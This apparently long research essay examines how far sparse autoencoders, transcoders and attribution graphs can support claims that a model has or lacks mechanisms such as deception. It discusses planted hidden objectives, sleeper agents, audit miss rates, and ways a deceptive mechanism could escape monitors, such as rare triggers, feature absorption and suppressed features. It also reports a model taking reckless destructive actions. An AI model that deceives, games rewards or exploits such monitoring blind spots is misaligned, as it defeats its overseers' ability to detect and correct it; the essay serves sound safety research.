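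If the first number drops from 1 to 0.5, the original network outputs (0.5, 1, 1), because its second and third outputs do not depend on the first input. The memorised feature's activation drops to 0.5, so it outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), unless other features make up the difference. The two networks therefore give the same output on p but different outputs when p changes slightly.

A researcher who tested this feature only by removing its output would miss the disagreement. Subtracting (1, 1, 1) from the original's output would leave zeros, which would affect any later layer that used those values. This would show that the values matter to later layers, but it wouldn't justify concluding that the model relies on its memory of p. To test how the original computed the values, she has to change something earlier and measure the effect.

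Even then, the way the graph is built almost guarantees that it will match the direct effect of one feature on the next, so the meaningful test is whether that effect continues through later steps to the output.

The extra penalty with which Olah removed this feature compares the Jacobians of the two networks. A Jacobian J is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and the penalty is

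‖J_original − J_transcoder‖²

summed over all entries. At p, the first three rows and columns of the original's Jacobian have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With the numbers above, the memorised feature has ones in all nine places. Six entries are wrong by 1, so the penalty is 6, while the reconstruction error is 0. Computing the full table would be extremely expensive for a large model, but researchers can estimate the penalty cheaply from random directions.

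Some other features stayed slightly rotated even with the penalty. A transcoder could also lower the penalty without matching the real mechanism, by learning features that have steep slopes but are barely active. Olah does not expect a perfect match to the Jacobian to be desirable, because in a network with superposition it includes small effects from unrelated concepts that share the same neurons.

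How much the transcoder memorises depends on how often its training data repeats the input, multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty. Large text collections contain many repeated passages, so transcoders could easily memorise some of them in practice. Language models memorise repeated passages too. If a transcoder has a feature for a famous quotation, the original model may well have memorised the quotation, but a low reconstruction error doesn't show whether it did.

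Olah thinks this is a problem mainly for replacements that model computation. A sparse autoencoder only describes what an activation contains, and he thinks many flaws are tolerable in such a description. By the same reasoning, "the model represents Texas" is a safer claim than "the model works out Texas from Dallas".

### What to call the thing that was found

Even when an internal state clearly affects behaviour, researchers may describe it wrongly. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, raise this problem especially clearly. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short English description, and a second copy turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for recovering the original activation. Šekrst and Geld report that the autoencoders for three Claude models leave roughly 20 to 40 percent of the variance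 unexplained.

Their objection would apply even if that figure were zero. Good reconstruction shows that the English text contains enough information to identify the activation, but the text could still be wrong about what the activation does.

In a simple reward-hacking experiment that Šekrst and Geld discuss, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description to say that even numbers were penalized rather than rewarded. They reconstructed activations from both versions and steered the model along the difference. The model's outputs changed, and they took this as evidence that the description had revealed a belief the model held before it chose. Šekrst and Geld accept that the described state affects the choice. But it might be a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards a particular output, and steering would have the same effect on either.

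The claim that a model believes it is being tested has the same difficulty. Several manipulations, including steering and making the prompts more realistic, moved the measure of this belief in the expected direction, which shows that some state distinguishes tests from real use. But that state could be tracking how artificial the prompt looks, in which case a monitor built on it would fail on a realistic test. An experiment with realistic tests and artificial-looking real requests might settle which of the two the state tracks, although reducing the reconstruction error would not.

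### Looking for a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have an objective that it would not reveal. As Lindsey and colleagues recount, the objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. The training data included fictional documents about a study that found biases in these reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training reinforced responses that exploited some of the biases and penalised the model for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit biases it had only read about. For instance, when asked for a poem, it often added a second rhyme about writing the poem.

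Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on this model and found one feature that was active almost exclusively on texts about the study or its biases. They then gave the model 100 short questions and statements, formatted as conversations with an assistant, and the feature was active on all of them. Without the formatting, it was active on only one, a request for a poem. The transcoder's training data included the fictional documents but no conversations, so the feature can't be a memorised conversation of the kind Olah's toy model would lead one to suspect.

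Suppressing this and several related features reduced the probability of the additional rhyme from about 48 percent to about 12 percent. Before suppression, the model's answer about law schools went on to recommend calling the emergency services in 42 percent of samples and voting in 56 percent. Suppressing the features reduced these rates to 6 and 0 percent. I think the evidence is very good that the original model contains a mechanism for pleasing reward models and that this mechanism affects its answers.

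However, Lindsey and colleagues already knew the hidden objective. A blind audit, in which the investigator knows only that something may be wrong, is a better test of whether replacement models help to find such mechanisms. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran such audits on a large scale. They trained each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery and secret loyalty to a country, into a version of Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, which gave 56 models. They then trained all of them not to confess.

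The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each condition, it could chat with the target model and use one additional tool. At the end of each audit, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits. The best tools worked without looking inside the model. Two came from Marks and colleagues. One makes the model write the user's next message, and the other makes it continue a plain text outside the chat format. Neither helped the agent on its own, but when a second model generated many varied prompts for them, the success rate rose to 53.2 percent with the user-message tool and 58.0 percent with the plain-text tool.

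Sparse autoencoders gave the agent little benefit on any type of target. The autoencoder tool ran 50 generic prompts through the model, listed the strongest features at each token position in one layer, and discarded positions where the features had no common theme. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce useful evidence without making the agent succeed more often, because the agent used it too little, could not separate the signal from the noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. The poor result may therefore be due to the agent rather than the autoencoder, and it doesn't show whether a smaller reconstruction error would have helped.

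Naming a behaviour is easier in one respect than claiming a mechanism, because an auditor can do it from the model's answers alone. Once the auditor has named the behaviour, they know where to look for the mechanism and can go straight to interventions. A claim that a mechanism is present can therefore succeed even if the hypothesis didn't come from a replacement model.

### How much of the behaviour

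Suppressing the features lowered the probability from 48 to 12 percent, but this doesn't establish that they account for three quarters of the additional rhymes. The remaining 12 percent could come from other mechanisms or from a part of the same mechanism that the transcoder missed. If the researchers pushed the features below zero, they may also have done more than remove them.

The large effect of suppressing a set of features can be misleading, because features that contribute little can still change the answer. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model with the hidden objective answered "Chocolate". The bias features contributed rather little in the attribution graph, less than general recipe features did, yet suppressing them changed the answer to "vegetables". If "chocolate" had 10 units of total support and "vegetables" had 9, suppressing features that supplied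 1.5 units, or 15 percent of the support for "chocolate", would be enough to change the answer.

Attribution graphs offer a more direct way to estimate shares, but reconstruction error puts a hard limit on the precision of these estimates. In the example graph with a replacement score of 0.61, the other 39 percent of the influence came through error nodes. If a mechanism carries 30 percent of the total influence along visible paths, its true share could be anywhere from 30 to 69 percent, depending on how much of the hidden influence belongs to it. The graph would therefore support the claim that the mechanism carries at least a quarter of the influence, but not that it carries most of it. Even this range assumes that the visible paths are correct.

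Another approach is to disable everything outside a proposed circuit and see how much of the behaviour is left. The result is a circuit faithfulness score:

F = E[m(circuit alone)] / E[m(full model)]

Here m is some measure of the behaviour. Wang and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 Small that picks the right name to complete a sentence. For this circuit, m is the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. They reported that the circuit recovered 87 percent of this difference.

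This score depends heavily on the method used to disable activations, called the ablation method. Researchers can set an activation to zero or replace it with either its average over many prompts or its value on a different prompt. Setting it to zero also removes information common to all the prompts, such as the fact that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include whatever supplies that information. Using an average over similar prompts keeps that information. Using a value from another prompt can favour a wrong answer.

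Wang and colleagues disabled whole attention heads by replacing their outputs with averages. In 2024, other researchers instead disabled the individual connections outside the circuit, and the average score rose to nearly 150 percent. Scores on some single prompts exceeded 10,000 percent.

The score also depends on how it is averaged, and errors in opposite directions can cancel to give a score near 100 percent. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit alone has 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's average gives a perfect score of 100 percent. Averaging the two prompts' ratios, 75 and 200 percent, gives 137.5 percent.

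Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, trace some of the instability to individual connections. They measured the importance of each connection in GPT-2 Small by replacing its value with the one from an altered prompt and recording how much the output changed. Across prompts for the same name task, the standard deviation of this effect was often about half its mean. With a fast approximation that researchers commonly use on larger models, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

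Some of this variation comes from the model itself, since a connection may matter more on one prompt than on another. Researchers can still estimate an average. If the standard deviation equals the mean, 100 independent prompts give the average to within about 10 percent. Deciding which connections belong to the circuit is harder, because small changes can move many of them across the cutoff.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the circuit search on 100 random resamplings of the same data, for three tasks and three small models. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72 percent of their connections. That seems to me a moderate amount of instability. Circuits for paraphrased prompts overlapped more, at 0.799.

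Changing the method could have a far larger effect. In one task, a version of Llama with about a billion parameters had to complete a range of years with a later year than the one given. One choice of settings produced a circuit with 28 connections, whose answers differed from the full model's on 19 percent of prompts. Another produced a circuit with 10 connections, whose answers differed on 20 percent. The reported overlap of 0.086 implies that the two circuits shared only three connections. The difference in size explains some of the low overlap, but two circuits can still be almost equally faithful and consist mostly of different parts.

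Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they count every connection equally, so there may be a stable core surrounded by less important connections that come and go. They made the exact measurements on only one model and one task. The circuits in all these experiments consisted of the original model's own components rather than those of a replacement model, so there was no reconstruction error. Even so, the measured share of the behaviour depended on the prompts, the ablation and the selection method. A smaller error would narrow the range in the attribution-graph example, but anyone who claims that a mechanism accounts for 87 percent of a behaviour also has to state how they disabled the rest of the model and which prompts they averaged over.

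## Claims that no mechanism of a given kind exists

Suppose a developer claims that a model has no mechanism for deceiving its users, and the evidence is that researchers searched a replacement model and found none. The argument needs three premises:

- Search: the researchers looked throughout the replacement model and found no deceptive mechanism.
- Appearance: any deceptive mechanism in the original model would appear in the replacement.
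- Recognition: the researchers would recognise it if it appeared.

The conclusion follows if all three are true, but each can fail separately. The chance d that the search would have found an existing mechanism is therefore a product:

d = d_search × d_appearance × d_recognition

Each factor is the chance that one step succeeds, given that the steps before it did. If the factors are 80, 70 and 60 percent, d is about 34 percent, and an unsuccessful search lowers a prior probability of 20 percent that the mechanism exists to about 14 percent. If a perfect reconstruction raised the appearance factor from 70 to 100 percent, the probability would fall to 11.5 percent instead. That assumption is optimistic because a reconstruction with zero error can still have the wrong mechanism. Reducing the error lowers the probability only slightly if the search was narrow or the labels were poor.

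### What the search covered

Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical team that reports finding no deception circuit after analyzing only 30 percent of a model's computations. If the circuit were equally likely to be anywhere in those computations, the search factor would be 0.3. That factor should be higher if the team looked first where it expected problems, as researchers usually do, and would be lower if the model had learned to avoid inspection.

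Nobody can read every feature closely. In another of their examples, a safety team examines the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, which would be about 0.003 percent of the 30 million features in Anthropic's transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team has to select these features by label or by an automatic score, so whether they include the important ones depends on how good the selection is.

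The choice of prompts narrows the search further. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which researchers interpret an input by reading off the features that are active on it. If a mechanism responds only to a certain passphrase and no prompt contains it, this procedure won't reveal the mechanism's features. Researchers can also browse features without choosing prompts, but to label a feature they still need texts that activate it.

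Developers may also claim that a mechanism is absent after they have tried to remove it. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which developers report that they have completely removed the circuit for deceptive behaviour, although a backup pathway has emerged since the removal. An earlier search couldn't have found this pathway in use, so the developers would have to search again.

Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report what fraction of the features or computations they examined. Instead of writing "no deception circuit exists", researchers might write that they found none among the nodes and edges with the top 10 percent of attribution scores. This makes the search premise much easier to defend, but the claim no longer covers the other 90 percent.

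### Why a good match does not guarantee appearance

Barez and colleagues see the central difficulty as telling whether a replacement has learned the original model's mechanisms or another way of producing the same behaviour, which they call the proxy fidelity problem. A replacement may have a mechanism that the original lacks, which can make a presence claim false, or omit one that the original has, which can make an absence claim false. Interventions in the original can reveal the first kind of error but not the second.

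Šekrst and Geld add that if faithfulness is tested by comparing outputs, two mechanisms that give the same output on every test count as equally faithful. In the passphrase example, a replacement that lacks the mechanism can produce the same output as one that has it on every prompt without the passphrase. Comparing activity at every layer doesn't distinguish them either if the mechanism is inactive at every layer on those prompts. Training has the same limitation, because if the training data never includes the passphrase, learning its effect doesn't lower the replacement's training loss.

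Barez and colleagues propose the interchange intervention as one remedy. Researchers run a model on two inputs, copy one internal variable's value from the first run into the second, and record how the output changes. If they do this to matching variables in the original model and the replacement, the outputs should change in the same way. Researchers can use this comparison as a test or train the replacement to pass it. It is stricter than matching outputs and would catch many replacements that produce the right answer through the wrong computation. But the result depends on which inputs researchers choose, and the comparison cannot detect a mechanism that is inactive in both runs and is not triggered by the copied value.

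### What the missing part consists of

If reconstruction errors were mostly noise, the appearance premise would be fairly safe. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much structure the errors have. They used publicly released autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and computed the error e on about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. They then looked for the matrix B that best predicts the error from the activation:

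e ≈ Bx

They fitted B on 150,000 of the activations and tested it on the rest. B's predictions accounted for about half of the variance of the error vector, ranging from 15 to 72 percent across autoencoders. The squared length of the error was even easier to predict, with a linear function of the activation typically accounting for over 90 percent of its variance and a range of 70 to 95 percent.

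The success of these predictions shows that the error isn't spread evenly over all directions. Engels and colleagues infer that the autoencoders mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. They also checked whether the predictions succeeded simply because the reconstructions were too short. The reconstructions were about 10 percent shorter than the activations, but the predicted errors pointed in a substantially different direction from the activations, so shortness could explain only part of the result. An absence claim based on these autoencoders therefore can't rely on the even spread that would have let it tolerate more error in the 1,000-dimension example.

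Engels and colleagues suggest that the error has three sources:

e = unlearned features + dense activity + introduced error

Unlearned features are ordinary features for which the autoencoder has no unit yet. Dense activity is anything in the original that is not a sparse sum of directions, such as noise or a representation with a more complicated shape. The autoencoder causes introduced error when it activates a learned feature by slightly the wrong amount or in slightly the wrong direction.

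Each source of reconstruction error affects an absence claim differently. A larger autoencoder might reveal a deceptive mechanism made of unlearned features, but if the mechanism were part of the dense activity, a larger autoencoder of the same kind might never represent it. Introduced error is the least worrying because it distorts features the autoencoder has found rather than leaving them out, although a distorted feature may be harder to recognise.

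To estimate how much a larger autoencoder would help, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to autoencoders for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active features per token:

u(W) = 0.186 + 2.708 W^(−0.317)

Here u is the unexplained share and W is the number of features. The second term shrinks as W grows and the first doesn't. They also found that the part of the error that a linear function of the activation could not predict stayed at about 12.2 percent of the total variance at every width. These two results together imply the following breakdown, in percent of the variance:

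| Number of features | Unexplained share | Unlearned features | Other predictable error | Unpredictable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31.1 | 12.5 | 6.4 | 12.2 |
| 131,072 | 25.1 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 12.2 |
| 1,048,576 | 21.9 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 12.2 |
| 1 billion | 19.0 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 12.2 |

The last row is an extrapolation to an autoencoder about a thousand times larger than any in the fit. Halving the contribution of unlearned features takes about nine times as many features, and even an infinitely large autoencoder would leave 18.6 percent unexplained.

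The floor of 18.6 percent isn't a law of nature. It assumes that the trend continues and that the number of active features stays at about 60. The unpredictable error was smaller when more features were active, and at some other layers it also fell somewhat as the autoencoders grew. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) writes the general relationship as

L(n, k) = A(k) n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

where L is the reconstruction loss, n is the number of features and k is the number active per token. B(k) is the variance that no dictionary of features can capture at that k. Researchers can try to lower it by letting more features be active, but this tends to make recognition harder.

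The problem also occurs in large models. For autoencoders trained on GPT-4's activations, a similar curve that uses training compute instead of width levels off with 9 percent unexplained. If the curve held far beyond the data, an autoencoder trained with as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining would still leave about 15 percent unexplained.

An error floor doesn't prove that the remaining error contains undiscovered features. Engels and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error. The one trained on the unpredictable part left 59 percent of it unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the predictable part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable on an automated test. They take this as evidence that the unpredictable part contains fewer undiscovered features and more error introduced by the original autoencoder.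 That would make absence claims easier to defend, but the gap between 59 and 54 percent is rather small, and the new autoencoder still found enough structure in the unpredictable part to reconstruct 41 percent of it.

Engels and colleagues found that large autoencoders mostly have trouble reconstructing the same tokens as small ones, so researchers also can't treat a larger autoencoder as an independent check. If a search with each autoencoder had a 50 percent chance of missing a mechanism, both would miss it 25 percent of the time if their failures were independent, but 50 percent of the time if the larger one always failed where the smaller one did.

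### How much the missing part matters to the model

Reconstruction errors change the original model's predictions more than random errors of the same size do. In a 2024 experiment on GPT-2 Small, replacing residual-stream activations with their reconstructions changed the predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as adding random errors of the same length, measured by KL divergence from the original predictions and averaged over 2 million tokens. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as random errors, but others did far more, with no obvious pattern in which tokens were most affected.

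According to Engels and colleagues, two follow-up studies found that this gap, which had seemed to be a strange defect of sparse autoencoders, disappears with a different comparison. The studies compared the reconstruction error with an error along the difference between two randomly chosen activations, rather than one in a completely random direction. Such an error resembles a change that different input text could cause, and it disturbs the output about as much as a reconstruction error does.

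The autoencoders' errors therefore affect the model about as much as one would expect from a real change in its activity of the same size. An absence claim would be easier to defend if the autoencoders had left out only activity that later layers ignore.

### Information that the features lose or misplace

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a more practical comparison by training linear probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Some probes used the model's raw activations, while others used only features from a sparse autoencoder. The probes on raw activations did extremely well, including on kinds of prompts not in their training data. Probes restricted to a moderate number of features could match this on familiar kinds of prompts but were clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse on unfamiliar prompts,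 which suggests that some information about harmful intent was in the reconstruction error.

When researchers can name a concept and illustrate it with examples, they are therefore often better off searching the raw activations, which doesn't require the appearance premise. This helps less with deception, because researchers can collect thousands of harmful prompts but have few confirmed examples of a model deceiving its users for reasons of its own. A probe trained on role-played lies might learn to detect role-play instead.

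Information can also survive the reconstruction and still end up in the wrong place. In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of the work of a general one. Suppose the original writes 5 units along a direction g whenever it deceives a user, and adds 5 units along another direction s when the deception is a false excuse for a delay. An autoencoder could represent a false excuse with two features, one for g and one for s:

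5g + 5s

It could also learn a single "excuse for a delay" feature that writes g + s, and activate it at 5. The reconstruction is the same, but only one feature is active, so the sparsity penalty favours this solution. The "deception" feature then responds to every deception except false excuses, so a researcher who monitors it will miss them even though the reconstruction error is zero.

Chanin and colleagues documented absorption in 2024 using the first letters of words. A feature that seemed to detect words beginning with S could be inactive on "short", because the feature for "short" had absorbed the information about its first letter. These gaps were easy to find because anyone can check how a word is spelled, but there is no similar list of correct answers for deception.

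### Why a low average is not enough

Suppose a mechanism is active on one token in a million, where it accounts for a quarter of the variance. If the replacement misses it completely, the average unexplained share rises by

0.000001 × 0.25 = 0.00000025

or 0.000025 percent. An error of 20 percent becomes 20.000025 percent. Only an unexplained share below 0.000025 percent would guarantee that the replacement captured any of the mechanism, and the floor that Engels and colleagues estimated is over 700,000 times higher.

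The mechanism could still be important. If the model produced 100 billion tokens a day, the mechanism would be active 100,000 times a day. But the 97,000 activations on which Engels and colleagues tested their predictions would have only a 9 percent chance of including one example. A sample would need about 3 million tokens to have a 95 percent chance, and it would have to resemble the text the model handles in real use. A trigger that users never type by accident would not appear in ordinary text at all.

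It is also uncertain how quickly autoencoders learn rare features as they get larger. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) analyses this with a simple model. A feature manifold is a concept with a continuous range of values, such as the position of a word in a line. An autoencoder can represent it coarsely with a few units or more precisely with many, so a larger autoencoder may keep using its extra units on common concepts instead of learning rare ones.

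In the model, the i-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the error on a concept falls as n^−β when the autoencoder gives it n units. If β is smaller than α, the number of concepts with at least one unit grows only as

D(N) ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

where N is the total number of units. In this case, the N needed to reach a concept of frequency p is proportional to p^(−1/(1+β)). With β = 0.2, reaching a concept that is 100 times rarer takes about 46 times as many units. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to N, which is much better. Either way, the autoencoder finds the concepts that reduce its average error most, and a rare deceptive mechanism would be a long way down that list.

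Researchers can do better by checking the error on individual tokens. Suppose the replacement usually leaves 20 percent of the variance unexplained, and on one token it also misses a mechanism that accounts for a quarter of the variance. The unexplained share on that token will be about 40 percent, twice the usual figure. The size of the error is normally so predictable that a token with twice the predicted error might stand out. The prediction would be unlikely to account for a rare mechanism, because the mechanism would have had almost no influence on the fit. This could be a useful warning, but it wouldn't show what the missing activity does, and it works only on inputs that researchers have run. Covering other inputs would require a bound on the worst possible error, which nobody can get from an average.

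### Whether anyone would recognise it

Even if the mechanism appears in the replacement, researchers may not recognize it. In Barez and colleagues' example, the team tests all 1,000 selected features, finds that none contributes to deceptive behaviour, and concludes that the model has become safer. But the team left out features with harmless descriptions, which can also contribute to deception.

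Some of these harmless descriptions would be mistakes, like the labels for addition that Anthropic's researchers had to correct, but others could be accurate. To deceive someone, a model has to represent what that person believes, predict how they will react to a statement, and choose its words accordingly. It needs the same abilities to teach, negotiate or write fiction. There may be no feature for "deception", only ordinary features combined in an unusual way, and a search through labels would not find that combination.

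A mechanism with many parts gives researchers several chances to notice it. If it had five features, each with an independent 30 percent chance of a suspicious label, the chance of at least one suspicious label would be 83 percent. But the same labelling method produces all five labels and may make the same mistake every time, so the chances are not independent.

Some features matter because they are inactive. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for declining to answer that are active by default, and that features for familiar names suppress them. This suppression is part of why the model answers questions about famous people.

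A deceptive mechanism could work in the same way. Suppose a feature for admitting a mistake becomes active when its input exceeds 5 units. The model has made a mistake, so the feature receives 8 units, but another feature subtracts 6, leaving 2, and the model does not admit the mistake. Because the suppressed feature has an activation of zero, all its outgoing edges have a weight of zero, and a graph of active features omits it. The graph may include the feature that suppressed it, but it can't show the suppression, because that edge would lead to the omitted feature.

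Researchers can look for such cases by comparing the prompt with a similar one on which the model does admit its mistake. Without such a comparison, there are too many candidates, because more than 99.999 percent of the features in Haiku's transcoder are inactive on a typical token, nearly all of them for uninteresting reasons.

A mechanism can also operate through the attention patterns, which attribution graphs treat as fixed. Suppose that an attention head chooses between two earlier tokens, one of which contains an instruction to be honest. If the scores for the two are equal except that the instruction has an advantage of 2 units, the head gives it 88 percent of its attention:

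e² / (e² + 1) ≈ 0.88

If a sign that nobody is monitoring the conversation lowers the instruction's attention score by 4 units, the instruction's share of attention falls to 12 percent. The attribution graph would show a weaker connection from the instruction to the answer, but it wouldn't show that the sign had weakened it, even if every MLP were reconstructed perfectly. To find the mechanism, researchers would have to explain the attention scores or intervene on the sign and recompute the attention pattern.

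### Measuring the miss rate with planted mechanisms

The objections so far show how a search could fail, but not how often it does. A defender of absence claims can reply that doctors rely on a blood test because they know how often it misses the disease, even if they don't know every way it could. Researchers could similarly plant deceptive mechanisms in a number of models, run the whole search on each, and count the misses. This would measure d directly, including the effects of reconstruction error, bad labels and any other source of misses, without requiring researchers to know what the unexplained share means.

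Barez and colleagues name the recall rate (the share of real problems that an audit finds) and performance on real cases as what matters most for auditing models.

The number of trials limits how strong a claim the results can support. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − m)^n. The highest miss rate that is still consistent with the result at 95 percent confidence is therefore

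m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 30 trials and no misses, the upper confidence limit on the miss rate is about 10 percent. Reducing it to 1 percent takes about 300 trials with no misses. A single miss in 30 trials raises the limit to about 15 percent.

If the prior probability that a mechanism exists is 20 percent, a search that finds nothing and has a 10 percent miss rate reduces that probability to about 2.4 percent. With a 1 percent miss rate, it falls to about 0.25 percent. That may be enough for many decisions, even though it isn't proof.

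The trials have to be independent, however, which is hard to arrange. AuditBench's 56 models, for instance, contain only 14 planted behaviours, with four versions of each. If a search can find a behaviour regardless of how researchers trained it into the model, the four versions are nearly the same trial. A search that found the planted behaviour in all 56 models could then support a limit of only about 19 percent, the figure for 14 trials, instead of 5 percent.

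Current searches often miss what they are looking for. Even with its best tool, the AuditBench agent missed the planted behaviour in 42 percent of audits. These audits tested whether the agent could name a behaviour, not whether it could find a mechanism, and a team of human experts might do better. But with a miss rate that high, the agent's failure to find anything in a model of unknown condition is little evidence that nothing is there.

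Some planted mechanisms have been much easier to detect. Barez and colleagues cite sleeper agents, models that researchers trained to behave badly only when a trigger appears. Standard behavioural tests can miss this behaviour, but in 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues detected it from the model's activations. The different results suggest that the miss rate depends heavily on the type of mechanism and the type of search, so a rate measured for one combination is weak evidence about the rate for another.

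The main weakness of this approach is that planted mechanisms may not resemble natural ones. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by briefly training the model on examples that all push it toward that behaviour, which could easily produce a strong, separate signal. A deceptive mechanism that emerged during ordinary training would have developed alongside the model's other abilities and might share many of their features. It might also be active less often than a planted one, which must occur often enough for researchers to confirm that it is there.

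The replacement model can also have an unfair advantage. Lindsey and colleagues could include the fictional documents behind the hidden objective in their transcoder's training data, but nobody could do the same for a mechanism of unknown origin.

A small difference between planted and natural mechanisms might not matter, but a minority of very different ones would. Suppose that 70 percent of natural mechanisms resemble the planted ones and the search misses 1 percent of them. If it misses 60 percent of the others, the overall miss rate is

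0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.187

or almost 19 percent. Running another thousand trials with the same kind of planted mechanism would not reveal this. More varied trials would be more useful, especially if one team tried to hide the mechanisms and another team searched without knowing which models had them. Some of the models should have none, because searchers who raise an alarm every time will never miss anything.

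Researchers could also make the planted mechanisms weaker or rarer until the search fails. This would give a detection limit, such as "we usually find mechanisms that are active on at least one token in 10,000". A developer could then claim that the model has no mechanism of this kind above that limit. The search could still miss unfamiliar mechanisms, but the limit would be much more informative than a reconstruction error.

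### The wording of developers' system cards

Developers now report some evidence from model internals in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. They often use this evidence to investigate behaviour they have already seen. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes attribution graphs, autoencoder features and other interpretability methods as "practical tools for investigating model behavior". These methods can be useful for such investigations even if they miss a great deal.

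In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. This is a presence claim, so it can tolerate fairly large reconstruction error if interventions support it, although "aware" may not be the right name for the internal state. If the analyses had found no sign of awareness, Anthropic could have reported that result, but claiming that the model is unaware that these actions are transgressive would have needed much more support, because it requires all three premises.

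Section headings can also claim that something is absent. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section titled "Ruling out encoded content in extended thinking". Extended thinking is the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, and encoded content would be information hidden in that text. The section is among the card's capability evaluations, separate from its analyses of the model's internals, but its title, taken literally, covers every possible code. A test can rule out particular codes, or show that rewording the reasoning doesn't change the model's performance on certain tasks. "We found no evidence of encoded content on these tasks" would be a safer title for either result.

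The same card describes large-scale monitoring of the model's internal activity during reinforcement learning. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the card, reports that the sparse autoencoder covered one layer, about two thirds of the way through a post-training snapshot of the model. *Section 4b*, another part of that summary, describes a pipeline that periodically sampled training transcripts and used features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and awareness of being evaluated.

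If this kind of monitoring raised no alarm about deception, the developer could report that the features labelled as deception were not unusually active at one layer in a sample of transcripts. The claim that the model did not deceive anyone during training would be far stronger, because it would also cover other layers and transcripts, deception that the autoencoder failed to represent, and deception involving features with other labels.

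Overconfident wording also affects other kinds of evidence. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum post, praises the card for being honest about its limits but argues that some of its verdicts are more confident than the methods warrant. One concern is that the evaluators come largely from the same family of models as the one they evaluate, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. A developer that uses one of its own models to label features would face a similar risk, because the labelling model might misdescribe exactly the features that matter.

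Developers could partly address this problem by running the same search on models with planted mechanisms and reporting how many it misses alongside the negative finding. A statement such as "We found no deceptive mechanism, and the same search missed 3 of 30 planted ones" would let readers judge how much weight to give the finding, at least for mechanisms like the planted ones.

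## Claims that the explanation is complete

If researchers could list every mechanism in a model, they could check that none of them causes it to deceive users by inspecting each one. Some claims of absence can be supported without a complete list, by a search with a known miss rate on planted mechanisms or, occasionally, by the model's architecture. For example, a model that processes at most 512 tokens at a time has no mechanism that responds to a word 600 tokens back, and researchers can be certain of this without understanding anything else about the model.

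A complete list would still be worth having, because it would also cover dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

### One behaviour and the whole model

A complete explanation of a whole model would include a complete explanation of each behaviour, but fully explaining some behaviours does not explain the whole model. A team that has fully explained a thousand behaviours might know nothing about the next one, and it would have no explanation for a behaviour that nobody has observed. A complete explanation of one behaviour can support the claim that a model refuses a certain kind of request only for the stated reasons, but not the claim that the model has no hidden objective.

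Even the smaller claim is difficult to establish. Bushnaq and colleagues split a small model's weights into simple pieces called subcomponents and traced how the model predicts the closing ">" after "< u , v". They pruned the graph of influences to 14 subcomponents. In the original model, removing the two with the largest direct influence lowered the probability of ">" from 54.7 to 4.6 percent. Removing only one of them lowered it to 15.8 or 24.3 percent, depending on which was removed.

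This is good evidence that both subcomponents help the model choose the right kind of bracket. But the probability moved largely to other closing marks such as ")", so something else in the network still indicated that a closing mark was due. Bushnaq and colleagues say that their fuller graph of the same prediction is much more complicated. Removing the listed parts shows whether the behaviour depends on them. To show that the list is complete, researchers also have to remove everything else and check that the behaviour remains.

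### Running only what is understood

*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) applies this problem to deception. Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team but wrote the post in a personal capacity. He asks how researchers who found no deception circuit would know they hadn't missed one, and whether they would need to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 percent of the model.

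One commenter replied that the missing part need not matter, because researchers who understand 99.9 percent of a model can run only that part and leave out any deceptive circuit in the other 0.1 percent. The commenter hoped that the understood part would be capable enough to automate research, or to serve as a trusted overseer while researchers worked to understand more.

Deploying the replacement model instead of the original changes which model the safety claim is about. Researchers no longer have to show that the part of the original that the replacement leaves out is harmless, because that part isn't running. The developer could not add the recorded errors back in, as researchers do in a local replacement model, because nobody has examined those errors.

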